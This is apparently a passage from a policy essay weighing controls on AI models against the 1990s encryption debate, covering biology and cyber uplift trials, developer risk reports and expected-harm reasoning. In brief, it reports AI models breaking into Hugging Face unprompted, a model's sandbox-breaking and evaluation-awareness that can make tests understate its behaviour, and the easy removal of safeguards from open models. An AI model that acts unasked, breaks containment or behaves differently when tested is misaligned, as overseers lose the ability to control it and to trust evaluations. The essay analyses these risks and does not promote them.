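### Reversibility, other means and victims

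Deaths are irreversible whichever tool contributed to them, but some of encryption's lesser harms can be undone. For example, the Dutch police eventually read the gangster's disk. But intelligence about an attack is much less useful after the attack has happened. Neither published encryption software nor published model weights can be recalled. AI's distinctive danger in this respect is biological, because an epidemic can continue after the attacker who started it is arrested.

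The fourth question favours encryption most clearly. Police who cannot read a message have many other ways to seek the information they want. Deeks, in *The International Legal Dynamics of Encryption*, notes that in some critical cases the NSA may be able to get the police into encrypted communications, though the police might be unable to use the result in court. In July 2026 the security technologist Schneier posted, in *Entries Tagged "crypto wars"*, the abstract of a sequel to Swire and Ahmad's 2012 article on encryption. The abstract describes roughly 2010 to 2015 as a "golden age of surveillance", because investigators could get from cloud companies what encryption hid in transit. Even with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and receiver can undo, it finds a large gap between the fear that investigators will lose all access and how messages actually travel.

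If an AI model gives someone a workable method of attack, the authorities' other ways of preventing the attack depend on its type. A biological attacker still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, and the authorities may catch him at either stage. Someone attacking computers needs little more than a connection, so much of the burden falls on the software's owners, who have to fix its faults before the attacker exploits them. If the model is closed, the authorities can at least ask the company running it for a record of its use.

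In the 1990s, encryption harmed third parties as well as people who chose to use it. Denning and Baugh cite the case, first told by Senator Charles Grassley, of an 11-year-old boy near Denver who killed himself after being molested. Investigators thought the boy's electronic organiser might identify the man, but they could not open it, and the inquiry had been on hold since February 1996. Victims of frauds and thefts that police could not trace were also third parties. The harms of encryption are spread over many separate crimes, each with its own offender, whereas the AI harm that worries defenders of controls would fall on a great many strangers at once, possibly in countries whose governments had no say over the model.

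Encryption also prevents some crimes, as Robert Litt of the Justice Department told the Senate while arguing the government's case (Litt (1998), in *Privacy in a Digital Age*), and AI models help defenders find faults. Anyone judging a control on either technology has to weigh these benefits against the harms.

### Cases that strain the distinction

Suppose a group that can already make a chemical weapon encrypts its plans, and the police seize a laptop but cannot read the plans before the attack. Encryption is then one of the reasons people died, even though it only concealed the plans. But a rule against strong encryption would have prevented the attack only if the group had obeyed it and found no other way to hide its plans. Denning and Baugh describe several other ways criminals hide information. In one Russian organised crime case, the most damaging evidence was on floppy disks, and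 investigators needed new warrants to search handbags and locked briefcases for disks and records. A Dallas detective told them that big drug dealers did not encrypt their calls but kept swapping cloned phones.

The concealment test fails in the opposite way for an AI model that only summarises public textbooks. The model helps with the task itself, so the test counts it as adding capability, but a patient reader could get the same material from a library. Its marginal risk may therefore be close to zero. The risk may be higher if the main obstacles are the time needed to find the relevant page and the skill to understand it, rather than access to the information. Only measurement can settle this.

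Defenders of AI controls have their clearest case in a model that writes working attack software, because an attacker can do damage with the software alone and needs no laboratory. But criminals already had such tools in the 1990s. Carlos Salgado used commonly available hacking programs and known security flaws to steal nearly 100,000 credit card numbers, and anyone could download RootKit, which hides an intruder's presence on a computer. The US government restricted encryption throughout the decade but made no comparable effort against hacking tools. A model adds little to the danger if it only reproduces such programs, but a great deal if it finds and exploits unknown flaws or lets an unskilled person do what Salgado did.

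Anonymity tools resemble encryption because they hide who is acting, but some crimes cannot work without them. James Bell's essay *Assassination Politics* proposed that people bet untraceable digital money on the date of an official's death, so that the killer, who would know the date, could collect the pool. Nobody would dare to bet or collect without anonymity, though it would not supply the weapon. Bell did not set up a betting pool, but he pleaded guilty to obstructing the Internal Revenue Service.

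In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned a real tool of this kind, Tornado Cash, which mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that nobody can easily trace it. The Treasury alleged that the service had laundered more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Thieves have trouble spending traceable coins, so hiding the trail is part of completing the theft. Farrell and Schneier argued in an essay that the government could regulate the software because of what it does, while researchers stayed free to publish and discuss its code. The Treasury withdrew the sanctions in 2025, after an appeals court ruled that it had exceeded its powers. The designers had deliberately given up the ability to update the software, and the mixing continued when its website went down.

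## What has been measured about AI help toward mass harm

Defenders of AI controls need evidence that AI models make attempts at mass harm more likely to succeed. Researchers cannot let volunteers build a weapon to test this, so they run uplift studies, in which people try harmless tasks that need some of the same skills.

Researchers typically recruit people with the background of the attackers they worry about and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use an AI model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same task, and the uplift is the difference between their results.

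Researchers can report the gap as a ratio or a difference, and the two can leave very different impressions. If 2 in 100 people succeed with the internet and 6 in 100 succeed with AI, AI has tripled the success rate, but 94 in 100 still fail. The ratio is the figure that matters for expected harm, while the difference shows how far most people still are from succeeding.

The design's main weakness is the harmless task, which covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. AI might help a lot with a part that was never the main obstacle, or fail at the part studied but help with another.

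### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to judge what an open-weight model adds to the risk of misuse. They wanted analysts to compare it with closed models and with older technology, instead of asking whether anyone could misuse it at all. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the record of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the framework's six steps:

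1. Specify the threat.
2. Work out how much of the risk exists without open models.
3. Work out which defences exist already.
4. Give evidence of the risk that releasing the weights adds.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A model that writes fraudulent emails may be capable of serious misuse and still add little risk, because criminals wrote such emails long before AI and mail filters that check the sender work equally well whoever composed the text. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would be assessed differently at the fifth step, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce than an email filter.

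Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to existing research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse, and found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was. They also found that researchers who disagreed had often studied different steps of the framework under different assumptions.

In July 2024, after a public consultation on open weights, the US Commerce Department found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out future restrictions, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks. Controlled studies from the period were consistent with that caution. OpenAI, for example, had tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students, and the gains it measured were too small to rule out chance.

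Since then, models have become much more capable, open models have followed the closed ones, and researchers have run larger trials. Comparing a model with a baseline has caught on more slowly, and according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not do it systematically.

The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. Suppose each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by a fifth over the previous one. Evaluators who compare each model only with its predecessor will find a small marginal risk each time, although the chance of success has grown more than sixfold in total. They can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with the internet and no AI.

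### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each funder had one representative on the advisory board.

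Participants worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), against five in the control group (6.6 percent). So few people succeeded that the comparison carries little information. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which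 ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55 percent of the control group, and AI users took about six days less. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It met that standard when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but excluding dropouts weakens the random comparison. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

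After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with no help (a multiplier of 1) or even slight harm, but hard to reconcile with an average multiplier much above 2.5. They estimated an 85.5 percent probability that AI gave some benefit.

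Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells.

Even the nine people who completed the core tasks had not shown that they could make a virus from start to finish, because the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials, divided the work into tasks, and simplified some of them.

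### Why that result does not settle the matter for newer models

Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case. How well the results apply to newer models depends on why the novices failed. Laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing a thing and watching others do it. If the novices failed for lack of it, a better model might have helped them only a little, but it could have helped them a lot if they failed because the models gave them wrong advice.

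In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the answer in the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The researchers work for SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the research organisation RAND. They concentrated on the DNA-assembly task, which begins with choosing which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join, a choice that a computer could make.

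The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having asked for the correct ones. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those at the bench. By the new count, only 29 people had chosen both the right pieces and a method that could work. Twelve people assembled the DNA. That is 21 percent of the 56, which seemed to point to a lack of practical skill, but 41 percent of the 29.

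Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41 percent as an upper bound on the success rate in the laboratory, because the people who chose wrongly might have failed anyway and those who chose well may have been more able. Still, the finding weakens the claim that tacit knowledge alone held the novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. That makes a larger uplift plausible, but they tested only the models' advice, not new volunteers in a laboratory.

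Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience offers much protection in any case. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest form of biological misuse needs only basic skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the control group managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. However, about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks of supervised access to a fully equipped laboratory.

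AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of test questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Unlike the interval from the laboratory trial, this one excludes the possibility of no effect. Both trials used models from 2025, so the difference in their results comes from the tasks and the people.

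Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that both groups answered, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts the novices' accuracy at about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it. These rounded figures give a ratio of about 3.4, not 4.16, so they are only approximate, but they suggest that novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

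Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. The novices overruled good answers or asked poor questions, so people who learn to use the models well could gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. If so, trials with novices may miss the people AI helps most.

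### What developers report about biological and chemical weapons

Most of the evidence about the newest models comes from the companies that sell them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of necessary steps. As of July 2025, the institute listed no human uplift trials by six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, although OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 study seems to qualify.

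These results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. In the model's *System card*, which describes its tests and risks, the company reported that it took this step because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons capable of mass harm. Anthropic calls this level of uplift ASL-3. It did not claim to have shown that the model could take a novice all the way to a weapon.

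Anthropic has since found that AI also helps people with much more training, at least with planning on paper. Biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost twice as high on a virology planning task as similar people with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with 33 such biologists, those using AI earned 0.64 of the available marks and those without it earned 0.37. The graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

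Anthropic uses two thresholds for its 2026 models: CB-1 for the ability to help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 for the ability to help create novel ones. In June 2026 it treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but it acknowledged uncertainty.

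Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the company's threshold for novel weapons, CB-2. A model that stayed below CB-2 in November therefore did not necessarily pass the same test as one that stayed below it in June.

The November model was Mythos 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its system card on an exercise in which teams of experts had 16 hours with the model to work on scenarios involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earth metals. No team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it. The model was good at literature search and computation, but it misjudged which ideas were new and which technical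 details mattered.

The comparison here is weaker than in a randomised trial because Anthropic's graders and participants estimated what would have happened without the model, rather than measuring it with a control group. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision that Mythos 5.2 remains below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not said what number would have changed it.

Tests may also understate what a model can do. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 produced more remarks about being under evaluation than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Outside organisations, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined the model before release.

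Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). That wording could also cover legitimate research, and the account is the company's own. If it is accurate, the people who sought help were trained scientists, a group the laboratory trial excluded.

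### Attacks on computers

Evidence about computer attacks can be more direct, because a researcher can ask a model to find a flaw in real software and then check whether the flaw exists. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. It scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April.

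Anthropic later tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 security flaws that other people had already found and published. Help Net Security reports that the model rediscovered 89.6 percent of them, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. Mythos 5.2 therefore missed little more than half as many. Because the flaws were public, descriptions of some of them may have been in the models' training data, and rediscovering a known flaw does not guarantee that a model can find a new one.

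Results from live software partly resolve that doubt. Mozilla, which uses Claude to look for flaws in Firefox, says Mythos 5.2 found them at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1. A security firm that Anthropic does not name found that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos discovered had been missed by every other leading model the firm had tried. These reports come from Anthropic and its partners, and they describe defenders using the model to repair software. The same ability would help an attacker who found the flaws first.

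In September 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. That rating, too, is a developer's judgement about its own model. The break-in at Hugging Face that July is stronger evidence in one respect, since the target was real. OpenAI's models broke in without being asked to and without guidance from a skilled human.

None of this strictly measures uplift, which is how much further an unskilled person gets with the model than without it. Benchmarks measure only how well a model performs. The difference may matter less for computer attacks than for biology, because the user has very little to do if a model can carry out an attack alone. Even after breaking into a computer, an attacker who wanted to kill many people would have to disable something on which lives depend, such as a hospital network or a power grid, and keep it disabled for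 long enough. A count of software flaws does not measure how likely that is.

### Open models without their safeguards

Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 to the public as Fable 5.2, with filters that block most biology research and many hacking tasks. Developers of open-weight models cannot enforce such filters, so the relevant test measures what a model can do after someone has tried to make it dangerous.

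Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested their risks by training gpt-oss to perform as well as possible on tasks related to biological threats and on hacking challenges. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which it requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the altered model's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly raise what open models could do in biology, and the finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

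OpenAI's study was a serious attempt to find the worst case, because OpenAI had better training tools than most attackers would have. But it compared models with one another and did not test people using them. A rating below "High" also does not mean that a model gives no help. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial became about four times as accurate with access to o3 and similar models. Comparing a model with other open models, as OpenAI did, can also make each release look harmless while the total help available from open models grows.

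Newer open models are much stronger. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, describes tests of several in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). Her team found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of the leading closed models. Removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and she thinks many capable actors could do it. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that resist tampering, but she is not sure they will ever succeed.

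*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which ordinary further training for harmless purposes unintentionally weakened a model's refusals, and standard tests often missed the change. It also points out that one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

In 2025, closed models did not offer much protection either. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. Developers have since added stronger filters, but Guerra warns that people will find ways around any single safeguard, including those on closed models.

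She also stresses that getting information from a model is one small step toward an attack, which would still require turning the agent into a weapon and releasing it. Removing a model's safeguards makes whatever help it can give available to anyone but does not increase that help.

### What rests on whom, and what nobody has measured

The results come from different kinds of source, and only some of them involve a comparison between people with and without AI.

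| Finding | Who measured it | People without AI for comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Little or modest uplift for novices in a laboratory, with mid-2025 models | Hong and colleagues, partly funded by an industry body | Yes |
| Large uplift for novices on computer-based biology tasks, with 2025 models | Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio | Yes |
| Better written plans from trained biologists | Anthropic | Yes |
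| Help with known weapons but not novel ones, for 2026 models | Anthropic | Partly; some evidence consists of experts' estimates |
| "Critical" ability in cybersecurity | OpenAI | Not a test of human uplift |
| Cheap removal of safeguards from open models | RAND | Not a test of human uplift |

No published trial appears to have put novices in a laboratory with models from 2026. Such a trial would be the most direct check on the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, but it would take months, and developers would probably release better models in that time. The laboratory trials have also left out people with substantial training. Written tests suggest that AI helps them, but nobody has measured whether it makes them succeed more often in the laboratory.

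Researchers know even less about AI's effect on a whole attack. Guerra calls the end-to-end risk "really hard to test", and the available studies are snapshots of single stages. A large uplift at one stage may not help much if the attacker cannot get the materials. Small gains at every stage, however, can multiply. An uplift of 1.4 at each of five stages would give more than a fivefold increase overall, if the gains were independent and the attacker had to pass every stage. The trial by Hong and colleagues cannot settle which pattern is closer to the truth, because its interval for the uplift on a single task runs from a loss to more than a doubling.

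The trials also don't measure how many people would attempt mass harm, a number that multiplies every other term in the expected-harm formula. Because the trials recruit volunteers and assign them a task, they don't show whether a capable assistant would encourage someone who would otherwise have done nothing, a possibility that Guerra raises.

The defenders' second premise, that capable AI can make mass harm more likely, therefore has good support for particular skills but only indirect support for a complete attack. In the randomised trials, AI clearly helped with computer-based tasks and probably helped a little with laboratory work, but developers have since surpassed the models used. The claim that the newest models would give dangerous help to a real attacker depends mainly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports about their own products.

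## Weighing a small chance of very large harm

Nobody has measured how much the newest AI models raise the chance of a complete mass-casualty attack. Defenders of controls can argue that even a small increase in the chance of an enormous loss may outweigh a control's drawbacks. Whether it does depends as much on how well the control works as on how bad the disaster would be.

### The calculation

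Let p be the chance of a mass-harm event in a given year if the tool did not exist, and H the harm the event would do. The expected harm, meaning the average over many such years, is p × H. If the tool multiplies the chance by u, the expected harm rises to u × p × H, so the tool has added (u − 1) × p × H. A control that removes a share e of the added risk brings a yearly benefit of:

e × (u − 1) × p × H

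As before, the control is worth having only if this exceeds its total cost, C, which here is a yearly figure. (In the formula for attacks that compared encryption with AI, u was the chance that the authorities fail to stop a plot. Here it is the factor by which the tool raises the yearly chance of disaster.)

An uplift trial does not measure u directly, because u covers everything the tool changes, including how many people try. If AI raised each attacker's chance of success by half and led a third more people to try, u would be 2.

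The figures below are illustrative. Suppose p is 0.1 percent, u is 2 and H is one million deaths. Without the tool, there are 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the tool adds another 1,000. In nearly every year nobody dies, but the tool raises the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century from about 10 percent to about 18 percent. The table gives the expected deaths a control would avert each year if H is one million and if it is ten million.

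| Share of the added risk removed (e) | H = 1 million deaths | H = 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 50 | 500 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

A control that is only partly effective can be worth having if the disaster is big enough. The 5 percent control does as much good against ten million deaths as the 50 percent control does against one million. But a control that removes none of the risk does no good, however large H is. Because a control's benefit depends on harm multiplied by enforceability, showing that AI threatens far more people than encryption did establishes only one of the factors.

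Here e is the share of the risk that a rule removes, not the share of users it blocks. A rule could keep 95 people in 100 away from a model and still have an e near zero if the other five include everyone who wants to kill. Its e could even be negative if it hampered defenders more than attackers.

Some controls only postpone the added risk. If a rule delays an open release by four months and removes all the added risk until then, it averts a third of one year's added deaths, about 333, but only once. By the seventh year, the 5 percent control has averted more deaths in total. If defenders used the four months to prepare, and this cut the added risk by a tenth permanently, the delay would avert another 100 deaths in each later year.

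Suppose a government will pay $10 million to avert one expected death, and a control costs $1 billion a year. With H at one million, the 50 percent control is worth $5 billion, five times its cost, while the 5 percent control is worth $500 million, half its cost. At that value of H, a control has to remove at least a tenth of the added risk to be worth its cost.

The same formula applies to encryption. Suppose an attack like the airliner plot that Freeh described to Congress would kill 4,000 people (H) and has a 5 percent chance of succeeding in any year, and that better concealment raises this chance by a quarter. Encryption then adds 50 expected deaths a year, a twentieth of the figure for AI. An encryption control with an e of 50 percent would avert 25 of those deaths, and so would an AI control with an e of 2.5 percent. Because AI adds more expected deaths, its controls would avert twenty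 times as many if they worked equally well, but that advantage disappears if they work only a twentieth as well. Judging how well the encryption controls worked requires looking at the history of the 1990s.

### The case for precaution

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Bostrom considers it lucky that a real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

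Bostrom measures the danger by ease of use as well as destructive power. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, he thinks most cities might escape. If the same team could make a biological agent in a year that killed billions after a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because one success would be enough. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them if they had obtained them.

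Bostrom's argument relies on what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and cannot be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

Partial controls are worth less against the easiest weapons, because so many people could use them. When an attack is rare, keeping the tool from half of the possible attackers roughly halves the risk. When thousands of people could use it, the remaining half may be more than enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of attackers would remove only 5 or 10 percent of the risk from technologies of this kind. Nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one attacker, a hundred or a hundred thousand, so he treats each order of magnitude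 as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers moves it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which makes a difference in 5 to 10 percent of cases if the uncertainty spans three to six orders. By the same reasoning, a rule that kept a dangerous AI model from half of its would-be abusers would have an e far below 50 percent if the model made killing easy enough.

Bostrom calls censorship of dangerous information a stopgap at best, since others will rediscover it. But he thinks a little extra time can help, especially if protective technologies arrive before the destructive ones. He also favours targeted measures in biology, such as background checks for laboratory staff and stricter checks on biotech suppliers' customers. He proposes that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. A closed AI model is a similar arrangement.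 Bostrom leaves open whether there is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that there is not.

Bostrom's figures are guesses. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks what officials should do when they cannot even guess. He follows the economist Frank Knight in distinguishing risk from uncertainty. Under uncertainty, officials can list the possible outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. Sunstein mentions AI as a possible example.

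If officials can at least put bounds on costs and benefits, Sunstein suggests a break-even test. A cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion should go ahead, however likely each figure in that range is. The same test can also justify rejecting a control. Sunstein would not ban a technology that does $500 million of harm if its benefits are at least $600 million.

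In the illustration, the 50 percent control costs $1 billion a year and breaks even if AI adds 1 in 5,000 to the yearly chance of an event that kills a million people. The 5 percent control, at the same cost, breaks even at 1 in 500. Officials who cannot estimate the added risk may still be able to judge whether it is above or below the break-even figure. If credible estimates fall on both sides, the test is inconclusive.

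When there are no usable bounds, one candidate is the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein takes from the philosopher John Rawls three conditions under which this is sensible:

1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities.
2. The person choosing cares little about any gain beyond what the safe option guarantees.
3. The other options could end in something no one could accept.

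Catastrophic misuse of AI plausibly meets the first and last conditions for maximin. The second is harder to meet because people care about what they might gain from AI, for instance in medicine. A rule that requires tests before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model gives up much less of that gain than a ban on open models, so it comes closer to meeting the second condition. Sunstein warns that maximin goes wrong when removing the worst case is very costly, forfeits large benefits or creates uncertain risks of its own. But in *Averting Catastrophe*, a book about disasters of many kinds, he argues that officials may still need maximin when they lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate.

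Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, uses the idea of an option from finance to argue that regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should give up something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in this sense, whereas a developer who withholds them can still publish them later.

A made-up example shows what the option is worth. An open model would bring benefits of 10 a year for ten years. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing it does harm of 500. The developer can:

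- publish now, for an expected value of 100 − 50 = 50;
- wait a year, learn whether the model is dangerous and publish only if it is safe, for 0.9 × 90 = 81;
- wait a year, learn nothing and publish anyway, for 90 − 50 = 40.

Waiting is therefore valuable only if someone uses the year to find out more and no competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

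### Invented numbers, failed attackers and dangerous controls

A critic can object that anyone free to choose p and H can justify anything. A one-in-a-million annual chance of killing all eight billion people gives 8,000 expected deaths a year, even if someone invented the threat. US officials have reasoned in a similar way. Under the "one per cent doctrine", which the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, officials were to treat a 1 percent chance that terrorists were getting a weapon of mass destruction as a certainty. Jeremy Waldron, reviewing a book by Sunstein in the London Review of Books, recalls soldiers flooding Grand Central Station at various times in 2003 and the public threat level repeatedly rising from yellow to orange. He thought the security agencies had no way of ordering their priorities. In the formula, the doctrine turns 1 percent into 100 percent,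 which makes every control against such a threat look a hundred times better and makes an unlikely threat look the same as a likely one.

The strongest form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls this form "literally paralyzing" because every course, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Restricting an open model could leave a hospital without a tool it needs to repair its software, but publishing the model could help someone attack the hospital.

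One reply is to consider only credible threats. Sunstein cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends a precautionary principle based on Rawls's conditions but requires the outcomes to be realistic. A terrorist group with a pathogen meets that requirement, because groups have tried to get one. The break-even test also helps, because critics and defenders have to argue about a threshold and neither side can just pick a convenient number.

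The value of p cannot be determined from history. No terrorist group has killed a million people, but fifty years without such an attack would be unsurprising whether the yearly chance were 1 percent, ten times the figure in the illustration, or 0.001 percent. The formula therefore helps structure the argument but does not settle it, and a defender of controls who presents 1,000 expected deaths a year as a finding misuses it.

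The smaller attacks on record mostly failed. Scott Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that the median death toll of the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist events is zero. The list also leaves out people the police caught before they released anything. He adds that most of the classic agents, such as anthrax, ricin and botulinum, do not scale up to mass killing.

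That is good evidence that p is low, though a median is the wrong measure of expected harm. If 99 attacks kill nobody and the hundredth kills a million people, the median is zero and the average is 10,000. The record also doesn't show that u is low. If past attackers failed because they were incompetent, a tool that supplies competence removes the reason they failed. Suppose p is only 0.001 percent, a hundredth of the figure in the illustration. Doubling it adds 10 expected deaths a year, which would justify very little, and u would have to be about 100 to add 1,000. Critics who rely on the record of failure and defenders who rely on the newest models disagree mostly about u, and the uplift trials give only indirect evidence about it.

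Controls can also cause a catastrophe. If a control adds a chance q each year of a disaster of size K, then C should include q × K along with the other costs. Suppose the institutions that enforce an AI control add 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a tyranny that kills a million people. That is 100 expected deaths a year, twice as many as the 5 percent control prevents and a fifth as many as the 50 percent control prevents. Anyone who counts unlikely disasters caused by the technology has to count those caused by the controls too.

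Bostrom provides more support for this objection than most people who make it. He concludes that only near-universal surveillance, with effective global governance, would protect civilisation against black balls in general. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones while software watches for suspicious activity. He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 percent of world output. The police would not need to break encryption, because they could see whatever people typed. Bostrom grants that such a system could entrench despots and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never lose power. He suggests dividing control among independent parties who would all have to consent before the system could operate, but he declines to say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

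Testing AI models before release is much less intrusive than the Panopticon, but it can partly substitute for it. Once a dangerous model is on millions of computers, the only way left to stop its misuse is to watch people, so someone who fears surveillance has a reason to want dangerous weights kept off those computers. That reason is weaker if enforcing the restriction means inspecting the computers. How governments have abused such powers is a separate consideration that affects how large q should be.

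### Acting early or waiting for a first incident

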